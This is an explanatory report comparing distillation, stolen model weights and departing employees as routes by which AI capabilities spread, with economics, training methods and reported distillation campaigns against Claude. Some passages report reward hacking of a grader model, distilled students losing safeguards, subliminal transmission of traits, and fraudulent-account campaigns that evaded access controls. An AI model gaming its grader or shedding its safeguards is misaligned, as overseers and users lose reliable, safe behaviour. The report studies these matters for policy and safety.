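# How AI capabilities spread: distillation and leaked weights compared with employees who change jobs

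## What can leave an AI laboratory, and by which routes?

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek train large AI models and sell access to them or give them away. A laboratory with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has an advantage over its rivals that it can lose in several ways. A rival can train its own model on the frontier model's answers, which engineers call distillation. A thief can steal the file that contains the model, or a careless employee can leak it. The people who built the model can also take jobs elsewhere. Economists have studied job moves in other industries for decades and measured how knowledge travels with workers and how much the law slows it. Whether those measurements apply to distillation or stolen models depends on what leaves the laboratory in each case.

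### From raw text to a product

A model of this kind is a network of many simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The weights are therefore the trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

Training proceeds in stages. During pre-training, the laboratory feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and the network learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but does not yet suit any particular job. In supervised fine-tuning, the laboratory trains the base model to imitate a much smaller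 set of good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical account of these systems, treats this stage mainly as drawing out and shaping abilities that pre-training has already produced. Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognize the right answer, but nobody has to supply that answer. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score (for instance, based on whether a computer program passes its tests), and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

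A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The developer may repeat the training stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek first fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again on the best outputs of that run and finished with more reinforcement learning.

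The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, has published an unusually complete record of the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. About 47 of those days went on pre-training and the stages attached to it, which used about 5.5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and nine went on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to $2.75 million. Developing a leading system from scratch costs far more, hundreds of millions of dollars according to Bengio and colleagues. The Olmo bill covers applying a recipe that the team had already worked out on smaller models, but not the research behind the recipe. Even with the recipe, the team ran fine-tuning at four different settings side by side, because they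 could not predict from theory which would work best. That kind of work produces know-how (knowledge of how to build and train models and of which attempts failed), which the cost of the final run does not reflect.

Most customers of a frontier model never receive its weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel between computer programs. The laboratory's machines run the model and return only the output. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Many US developers that sell access also hide the chain of thought because a rival could train on it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

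### Four routes out of one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory opens a new reasoning model to customers. A rival with good engineers, a weaker model and a tenth of the laboratory's computing power wants to catch up.

A laboratory's outputs leave first because it sells them. Within a day, a rival can open accounts, send in thousands of hard problems and store the answers. To gain any new ability, it must then train its own model (the student) on these answers from the laboratory's model (the teacher). This is distillation in the broad, current sense. In an older and narrower sense, the student matches the teacher's full output probabilities, which an ordinary customer does not usually see. CNAS also counts it as distillation when the rival uses the teacher to clean its training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Distillation is unauthorized if the laboratory's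 terms of use forbid it or if the laboratory has barred the rival from access.

Rivals can start distilling a new model quickly. CNAS cites a report by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told US senators in April 2026 that distillation lets developers speed up or skip parts of training but does not let them take a whole model (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Bengio and colleagues also point out that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it requires an existing teacher model.

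A rival that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as the file arrived, provided it had the chips. By Toner's estimate, the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so getting them out is hard but possible. The rival would then have the abilities that the laboratory's customers pay for, without the team, the months or the money that went into them, and it could retrain the model for purposes the laboratory would refuse. But it would not know which mixture of data produced the model, or which mixtures the laboratory had tried and dropped. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 along with the final weights because they see the weights as only the end point of the work.

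The laboratory's staff have written part of that history down in code, experiment logs and chat messages. Toner calls the valuable part "algorithmic secrets": model designs, training recipes, practical tricks and new research ideas. One such secret may fit into a single sentence. Training data can leave by the same route, though it is much bulkier. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. A few months later hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories, so a leak can also start at a supplier.

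A rival can start planning as soon as it gets a stolen recipe, but it then has to train a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, describes a hypothetical company that instantly understands a competitor's advance. The company would still need a new training run of, say, three months, while the competitor gained further ground. The recipe does let the rival skip some of the experiments that led to it. This could save a lot of computing power, since laboratories use most of theirs on experiments.

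An honest engineer who leaves for a rival takes no files, but she does take her memory and judgment. Toner told the senators that algorithmic secrets frequently cross between companies in researchers' heads. The engineer could immediately warn her new colleagues about an approach that looks promising but fails, though the law may not allow it. Much of what she knows, such as how a training run tends to look shortly before it goes wrong, is what economists call tacit knowledge. Nobody has written it down, and people learn it mainly by working with those who have it, so the rival gets most of her value over months. She can also work for only one employer at a time, while a file can go to a hundred. Epoch AI observes that researchers leave laboratories with little computing power for those with a lot of it, as well as the reverse.

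A rival can also catch up when the only thing to leave a laboratory is a public announcement. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. Epoch AI suggests that simply knowing something is possible may prompt others to work on it. A rival's fast progress alone is therefore weak evidence that it distilled or stole anything.

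### Spillovers and the law

Economists speak of a spillover when one firm's research benefits another firm that did not pay for it. Two of the legal tools firms have against spillovers matter especially when staff leave. The first is trade secret law. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, sets three conditions: the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The instruction excludes our engineer's personal skills and talents, including those she developed on the job, but facts she has memorized may qualify.

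A non-compete agreement avoids that sorting problem by restricting the person instead of the information. It bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for a time after leaving, and the employer does not have to show that she took anything. Roughly 20 percent of US workers have one, according to *The Effect of Noncompete Enforceability on Productivity* (Chang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The share is higher in technical work. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) cites a survey in which 35 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations had signed one in 2014.

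### Arrow's trade-off

Blocking spillovers also has a downside. Arrow (1962) gave the classic account of it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, starting from the fact that information often costs very little to pass on. If it costs nothing, the best use of existing knowledge is to let everyone have it for free, but then no firm has a commercial reason to produce more.

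Suppose, to illustrate the conflict, that a training method costs $100 million to discover and would save each of five laboratories $150 million. If the discoverer keeps the method secret, it comes out $50 million ahead, and the other four miss out on $600 million in total savings. If the method spreads at once, the five laboratories save $750 million in total. Competition then pushes prices down and the savings pass to customers, so the discoverer has spent $100 million without gaining a lead. A laboratory that foresees this will not start the research, and none of the savings will occur. Arrow therefore expected private firms to do too little research, and the results to be underused wherever firms did profit from them.

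Kenneth Arrow did not think the law could make knowledge fully ownable. He argued that using information productively reveals some of it, that workers carry it between firms, and that it is hard to distinguish one item of information from a similar one. The first point applies well to an API, since a laboratory cannot sell its model's answers without showing them.

Arrow gives two further reasons against heavy restriction. First, information is also the main input to later research, so a barrier that protects one invention can slow later ones. Second, a firm with a secure monopoly gains less from a new invention than a competitor would, because the invention partly replaces profits the firm already has. Arrow allowed that a monopolist may be better able to keep the returns from its inventions, which would strengthen its incentive to invent. His essay establishes the direction of these effects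 but not their size.

### How economists measure the effect of a law

US states have changed their rules on non-competes at different times, so economists can compare states that changed their law with states that didn't. Suppose State A makes the agreements easier to enforce and State B leaves its law alone. Inventors in A file 1,000 patents in the year before the change and 1,020 in the year after, while inventors in B file 900 and then 1,000. B's rise of 100 indicates how much A's count would have risen without the change, so A should have reached 1,100, and the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 80 patents. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this method "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". It relies on the assumption that A's count would have grown by as much as B's without the new law. The states need not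 start with equal counts, as *Understanding Difference-in-differences methods to evaluate policy effects with staggered adoption* (2024) explains, but with two groups and two periods nobody can test the assumption directly. With more years of data, researchers can check whether the states' counts moved in parallel before the change. Johnson and colleagues use every state's law from 1991 to 2014, and most of the changes came from court rulings. The comparison can also mislead if A's law affects B. Inventors who move from A to B lower A's count and raise B's, which makes the national loss look bigger than it is. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on whole fields of technology across the country.

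### The safety aim

Their main outcome is the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. This measures how much invention goes on, but not whether an invention is dangerous. The omission matters for AI because containment, meaning any measure to stop or delay the spread of a capability to others, is meant to prevent harm as well as protect profits. Toner reports that the laboratories' own safety documents name severe risks from models they may soon build, including help with sophisticated cyberattacks and with biological attacks by amateurs. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Someone who has the weights can try to remove such safeguards through further training.

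CNAS is more concerned about states. It reports that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and expects more capable Chinese models to make intrusions into American infrastructure faster and harder to detect. CNAS argues for countermeasures but concedes that nobody can yet measure precisely how much distillation has added to Chinese capabilities.

Arrow's framework needs adjusting for dangerous capabilities. It treats every additional user of existing knowledge as a gain, and the reason to withhold knowledge is to fund the next invention. But if the knowledge helps someone build a weapon, an additional user can harm people outside both the laboratory and its rival. An estimate of the patents lost to a strict non-compete law can still measure part of the innovation lost to containment, but not the attacks that containment might prevent.

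The two aims can also call for different measures. A laboratory worried about its revenue will watch the well-funded rival a few months behind it, while a government trying to prevent a biological attack also has to think about small groups. Such a group could never train a frontier model, so it would have little use for a departing engineer, but it might run a stolen model on rented chips.

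## What does a model learn from another model's outputs?

A thief who runs a stolen model has all of its abilities at once, whereas a student model has to acquire them through training. The student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal and what its own network has room for. Distillation got its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Hinton and colleagues preferred to see a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than identify it with the weights as people tend to do. A second network with quite different weights could learn that mapping, but the mapping does not include how the teacher's developers arrived at it.

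### Softened probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a teacher model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" with a vocabulary of only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "carrot", which it scores at 6, 2 and −2. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 percent. At a temperature of 4, they become 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. "Sydney" is a far better wrong answer than "carrot", and the softened probabilities give that difference much more influence on the student's training. Hinton and colleagues thought that the relative probabilities of wrong answers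 contain much of what a network has learned.

To distill, the trainer gives both models the same input and softens both sets of probabilities at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities *q* closer to the teacher's *p*. If the trainer also knows the correct answer *c*, a second term can reward the student for choosing it. Training reduces the quantity

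$$L = (1-a)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + a\,\big(-\log q'_c\big)$$

where *q′* is the student's probability at a temperature of 1 and *a* is the share of the second term. A small share usually worked best. The factor *T*² compensates for the weaker pull of softened probabilities.

Suppose a student scores "Canberra" at 2 and the other two tokens at 1 each. If it learns only that "Canberra" is correct, training lowers the scores of both wrong answers equally. With the teacher's softened probabilities, training lowers the score of "carrot" about 3.6 times as much as that of "Sydney", so the same example also teaches the student that "Sydney" is the more plausible wrong answer.

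Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognized 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the size of the correction by looking at the test results, so the second figure is slightly inflated. The smaller network had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave for images of other digits.

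A speech recognition experiment had a similar result. Combining ten networks raised accuracy from 58.9 to 61.1 percent, and a single network trained on their combined outputs reached 60.8 percent.

### When only the text is visible

An ordinary API customer sees only the tokens the model chose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out distillation in the original sense. The trainer has to use supervised fine-tuning, which treats the teacher's text as the right answer and trains the student to give each of its tokens a higher probability. In the formula above, only the second term remains, with the teacher's token in place of *c*.

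A single answer contains much less information than a full set of probabilities. Someone who asked our imaginary teacher the Australia question 100 times would see "Sydney" about twice, and would need about 3,000 attempts to see "carrot" once. Repeated sampling recovers some of the information the API doesn't return, but the customer pays for every answer.

Early models trained on ChatGPT's outputs seemed to show that a model could learn another model's abilities from its text alone. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, which they collected from the web without using OpenAI's API. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70 percent of the best fine-tuned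 model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fine-tuning lowered the score of the base model with 13 billion weights from 20 percent to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The model had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, it produced a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81 percent. It also adopted an authoritative tone, which probably helped to mislead the crowd workers.

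Narrower copying worked better, and the same model reached 27 percent when Gudibande and colleagues trained it instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and that light fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. On this view, a rival with a weak base model gains little from a broad sample of a better model's conversations. However, the experiment used small models and ordinary chat, and both have changed since.

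### Learning from worked solutions

The answer to a problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, is a whole number of at most three digits, and a student model can learn very little from that number alone. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, including checks and abandoned attempts, and the student can learn from each token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a large experiment of this kind. The company had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct, readable solutions. This produced about 600,000 examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, partly from an older model's training data. It then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the whole set, going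 through it two or three times.

DeepSeek owned the teacher and could have recorded its probabilities, but the paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, with no reinforcement learning for the students. The experiment therefore indicates what an outsider with access to the chains of thought could achieve. Producing the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. It puts the total cost of R1 at $294,000, excluding the base model.

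The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. MATH-500 is another set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, final version | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Intermediate version that wrote the solutions | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
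| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), no reasoning training | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student in the table has about a twentieth as many weights as R1. On the AIME it scores less than one problem out of 30 below the version of R1 that generated its training examples, but on GPQA it is almost nine points behind. Ways of working through a problem seem to transfer more completely than knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues said about pre-training.

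Smaller students score lower. The smallest one solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but does much worse in science and programming, and its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The students also differ in their starting models. The two smallest started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that already specialized in mathematics, and the two larger ones from general versions.

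DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-weight model could reach the same level without distillation. It gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled student, which also scored higher on the other three tests. For a model of this size, copying solutions worked better than discovering them. But the copied solutions came from a much larger model, which had to be trained with reinforcement learning first. The paper does not compare the computing power used by the two methods or test them in combination, although DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially.

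### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

DeepSeek published its student models but not a guide to choosing the training examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to develop one. In each, they changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model on them and measured its average score on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

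The most surprising result was that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, which beats it by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. With math problems as training material, QwQ's students averaged 44.2 percent, against 41.6 for R1's. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 30.6.

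Other findings also went against common practice. Two good sources of programming questions gave better results than a mixture of sixteen. Removing answers that looked wrong did not help noticeably. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was about as useful as finding new questions, so a large data set is much easier to build.

Guha and colleagues then applied their best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's own student of the same size. OpenThinker3-7B had the weaker teacher, so the recipe and the larger data set probably account for most of the gain. Distilling well therefore takes know-how that the teacher's answers do not supply.

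Olmo 3 used the OpenThoughts work in its recipe. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight reasoning model came close to Qwen 3, a leading open-weight model of the same size, after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several ingredients, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that both the OpenThoughts and the Olmo teams struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. In his earlier essay, he described cases where a new teacher's outputs made the student worse, and he called the whole matter a research problem. A rival that loses access to the newest frontier model may therefore lose less than the difference in test scores suggests.

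### The teacher as editor and judge

A strong model can also improve a weaker one without writing any of the text the weaker one learns to produce. Guha and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rate the difficulty of programming questions, then trained on the hardest. For mathematics, they kept the questions that drew the longest responses from an OpenAI model. These filters raised average scores by four to six points compared with a random selection of questions. According to Interconnects, most distillation consists of processing and refining existing data in this way, which many different models can do.

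A teacher model can also grade answers. For problems where no simple rule could check the answer, DeepSeek gave its older model V3 the question, a reference answer and the new attempt, and asked for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It used the verdicts to choose which solutions went into the fine-tuning data. In reinforcement learning, such verdicts can serve as scores for the student's attempts. A verdict contains far less information than a worked solution, but it applies to the student's own work.

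A model that grades another model's answers makes mistakes, and training can reward answers that exploit them. DeepSeek used a model to score the helpfulness of R1's answers, and the scores kept rising while R1's results on programming problems got worse. Lambert doubts that developers use the most powerful models as graders in large-scale reinforcement learning, because the process is messy and would cost too much.

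### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has a weakness that grows with the length of the answer. During training, the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, and one odd step may put it in a position that no training example covered. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes *on-policy distillation*, which addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores every token.

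*Nash-MOPD* (2026) gives the usual formula. At each position in the student's text, training reduces

$$D = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where *q* again stands for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's, now normally without softening. Each term counts in proportion to the student's own probability, so the method mainly suppresses what the student is likely to write and the teacher is not. Our student from the Australia example gives "Sydney" and "carrot" 21 percent each. "Carrot" adds 1.37 to *D* and "Sydney" only 0.52, because the teacher considers "carrot" so much less likely.

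This combines the advantages of two older methods. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own attempts, but it gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. The method also works for agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine to carry out tasks in many steps. *SAIL* (2026) trains a model for scientific work, and its teacher scores each of the student's tokens using the same context the student had, including the tools' replies. Training ignores the replies themselves because the student did not generate them.

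Several developers now use on-policy distillation to merge their own models. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming. It then trained a single student model on the student's own attempts, with the specialist for each field as the teacher. The student matched or beat the best specialist in most fields. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that for a later version, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi also rewarded the student for correct final results, so that no single teacher would limit its performance. A model can also be its own teacher if it receives extra context or feedback when acting as the teacher, which *MOPD-Router* (2026) calls self-distillation.

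The formula requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which a rival cannot get from an API that returns only finished answers. Comparing whole sets of probabilities also requires both models to divide text into compatible tokens. A developer can meet these conditions most easily with its own models or with open-weight ones. A customer of a closed model can still ask it to grade or comment on a student's attempt, but this feedback is much less detailed than the probabilities.

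### Where copying stops working

A student model that is too small can't learn everything its teacher can do. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Hinton and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained small networks to recognize digits. Lower temperatures worked best for a student with only 30 units in each layer, probably because a network that small learns better when it ignores the answers its teacher considers least likely.

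Test scores can also exaggerate what a student has learned, because researchers choose the training questions with certain tests in mind, and the student then improves most on those tests. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting some tests aside until their recipe was final. OpenThinker3-7B did well on most of them. But on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 10.2 percent, while DeepSeek's student scored 12.4 percent.

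The third limit is the need for practice. A person can watch an expert repair engines for weeks and still have to learn by repairing some. Lambert makes a comparable point about large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into generating attempts and the student model has to generate them itself. He thinks fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers is most useful for getting started in a field where the developer has little data. A long period of data filtering and further reinforcement learning then follows. He also thinks distillation contributed a larger share of a model's final performance before developers expanded reinforcement learning.

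A student can nevertheless overtake its teacher if its developers select only the teacher's correct answers, draw on several teachers or add reinforcement learning, as MiMo's developers did. Gudibande and colleagues considered the teacher's ability a rough upper limit, which is reasonable for a student that only imitates. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. In its paper, DeepSeek is more cautious about the frontier, where it expects progress to require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

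### Hidden traits

A student model can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Models trained on Claude's answers may call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to their learning to predict text in which such phrases recur. Developers can also train on another model's outputs unintentionally. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages used to train its base model, although it says it didn't include them deliberately. A model's use of another model's name or phrases is therefore weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

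In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the sequences, which contained no references to cats. Some students still came to favor cats, and might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about their favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google.

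If harmless-looking data can transmit a preference, reading the data will not reveal every trait a student might inherit. However, Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, as they usually do when the student belongs to a rival. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. It examines only open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers who distill their own models have more reason to worry about subliminal learning than a laboratory whose competitor copies its answers.

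### Lost safeguards

Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic when trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations. Those conversations included refusals, and the students learned to refuse in a similar way. Safeguards can therefore pass to a student if the training text contains them.

Worked solutions to math problems usually include no examples of a model refusing a request. DeepSeek also took the students' reasoning examples from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through its final round of reinforcement learning, which provided most of its harmlessness training. The students received no reinforcement learning of their own, so they missed a stage that had made R1 safer.

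Later tests suggest that the problem is general. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared many models and found that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safeguards, whether or not the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering. *HarmThoughts* (2026) collected harmful reasoning from four open-weight models, including two of DeepSeek's students and an early OpenThinker. Many responses complied with harmful requests without any special trick to get around the safeguards. The fourth model was QwQ-32B, which is better known as a teacher, so distillation cannot be the only cause.

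Filtering out flawed examples can leave little training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined chains of thought that a teacher had written in response to harmful requests. In some, the teacher failed to identify the request as harmful. In others, it went back and forth on whether to comply, or explained dangerous details before reaching an answer. Removing every example with any of these flaws would have left only 6.6 percent of the data.

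Developers can try to restore the safeguards afterwards by training the student on safety examples from another teacher, but *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that such examples had uneven effects and often weakened the student's reasoning. Its own method trains the student on safe answers that the student wrote itself. Trained this way, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights gave harmful responses in 22.5 percent of cases across three tests, compared with 46.6 percent for a method that only inserts a safety reminder at the start of the reasoning.

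## How much have rival developers gained from distillation?

Experiments with known teacher and student models, such as DeepSeek's, show that distillation can improve a model a great deal, but not how much it has improved the models that compete with those of frontier laboratories. Developers that use unauthorized distillation have no reason to disclose it, and most of the evidence comes from the laboratories that accuse them.

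### The accusations

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts.

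MiniMax and Moonshot focused on programming and on agents that use tools. DeepSeek sent fewer but more varied requests. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought for fine-tuning. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a teacher model can do during reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

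Anthropic attributes each campaign to its developer "with high confidence", citing network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post does not include the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot verify the attributions.

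OpenAI and Google made similar reports in the same month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and some of it to Russia. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' chains of thought, but CNAS notes that Google did not say who was behind the campaign.

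In June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that the alleged attack involved 28.8 million exchanges. They took place from April 22 to June 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP describes all these counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

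The US government added its own accusations in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

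That month Anthropic also reported that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. WDEZ, an American radio station, lists Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among those Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two sources of training data that a count of fraudulent exchanges could miss. Some laboratories buy transcripts of other people's conversations with American models from resellers who saved them. Others pass their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and keep the answers.

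The developers have said little in reply that outsiders can check. DeepSeek denies deliberately including OpenAI's answers in the training data of R1's base model. A Moonshot employee publicly mocked the accusation against the company's Kimi K3 model, with an argument about timing that is examined below.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Nathan Lambert has suggested that an exchange of this kind contains around 10,000 tokens, which would put the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report at about 160 billion tokens. CNAS cites a range from Lambert of 150 to 400 billion tokens, and the upper figure works out to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

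For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller student models on about 800,000 examples, and it used much the same material for R1 itself. Epoch AI assumes 5,000 tokens per example, which gives 4 billion tokens, while CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion. The exchanges would therefore contain 25 to 40 times as much text as a data set that was enough to turn ordinary models into good reasoning models.

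The total hides large differences between the developers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 45 to 72 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 20 to 33 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 5 to 9 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.2 to 0.4 times |

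If the three developers in the February report had shared the tokens equally, each would have received 50 to 133 billion, based on Lambert's range. That is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims. The shares were also unequal, and DeepSeek collected less text from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1, at least in the traffic that Anthropic detected.

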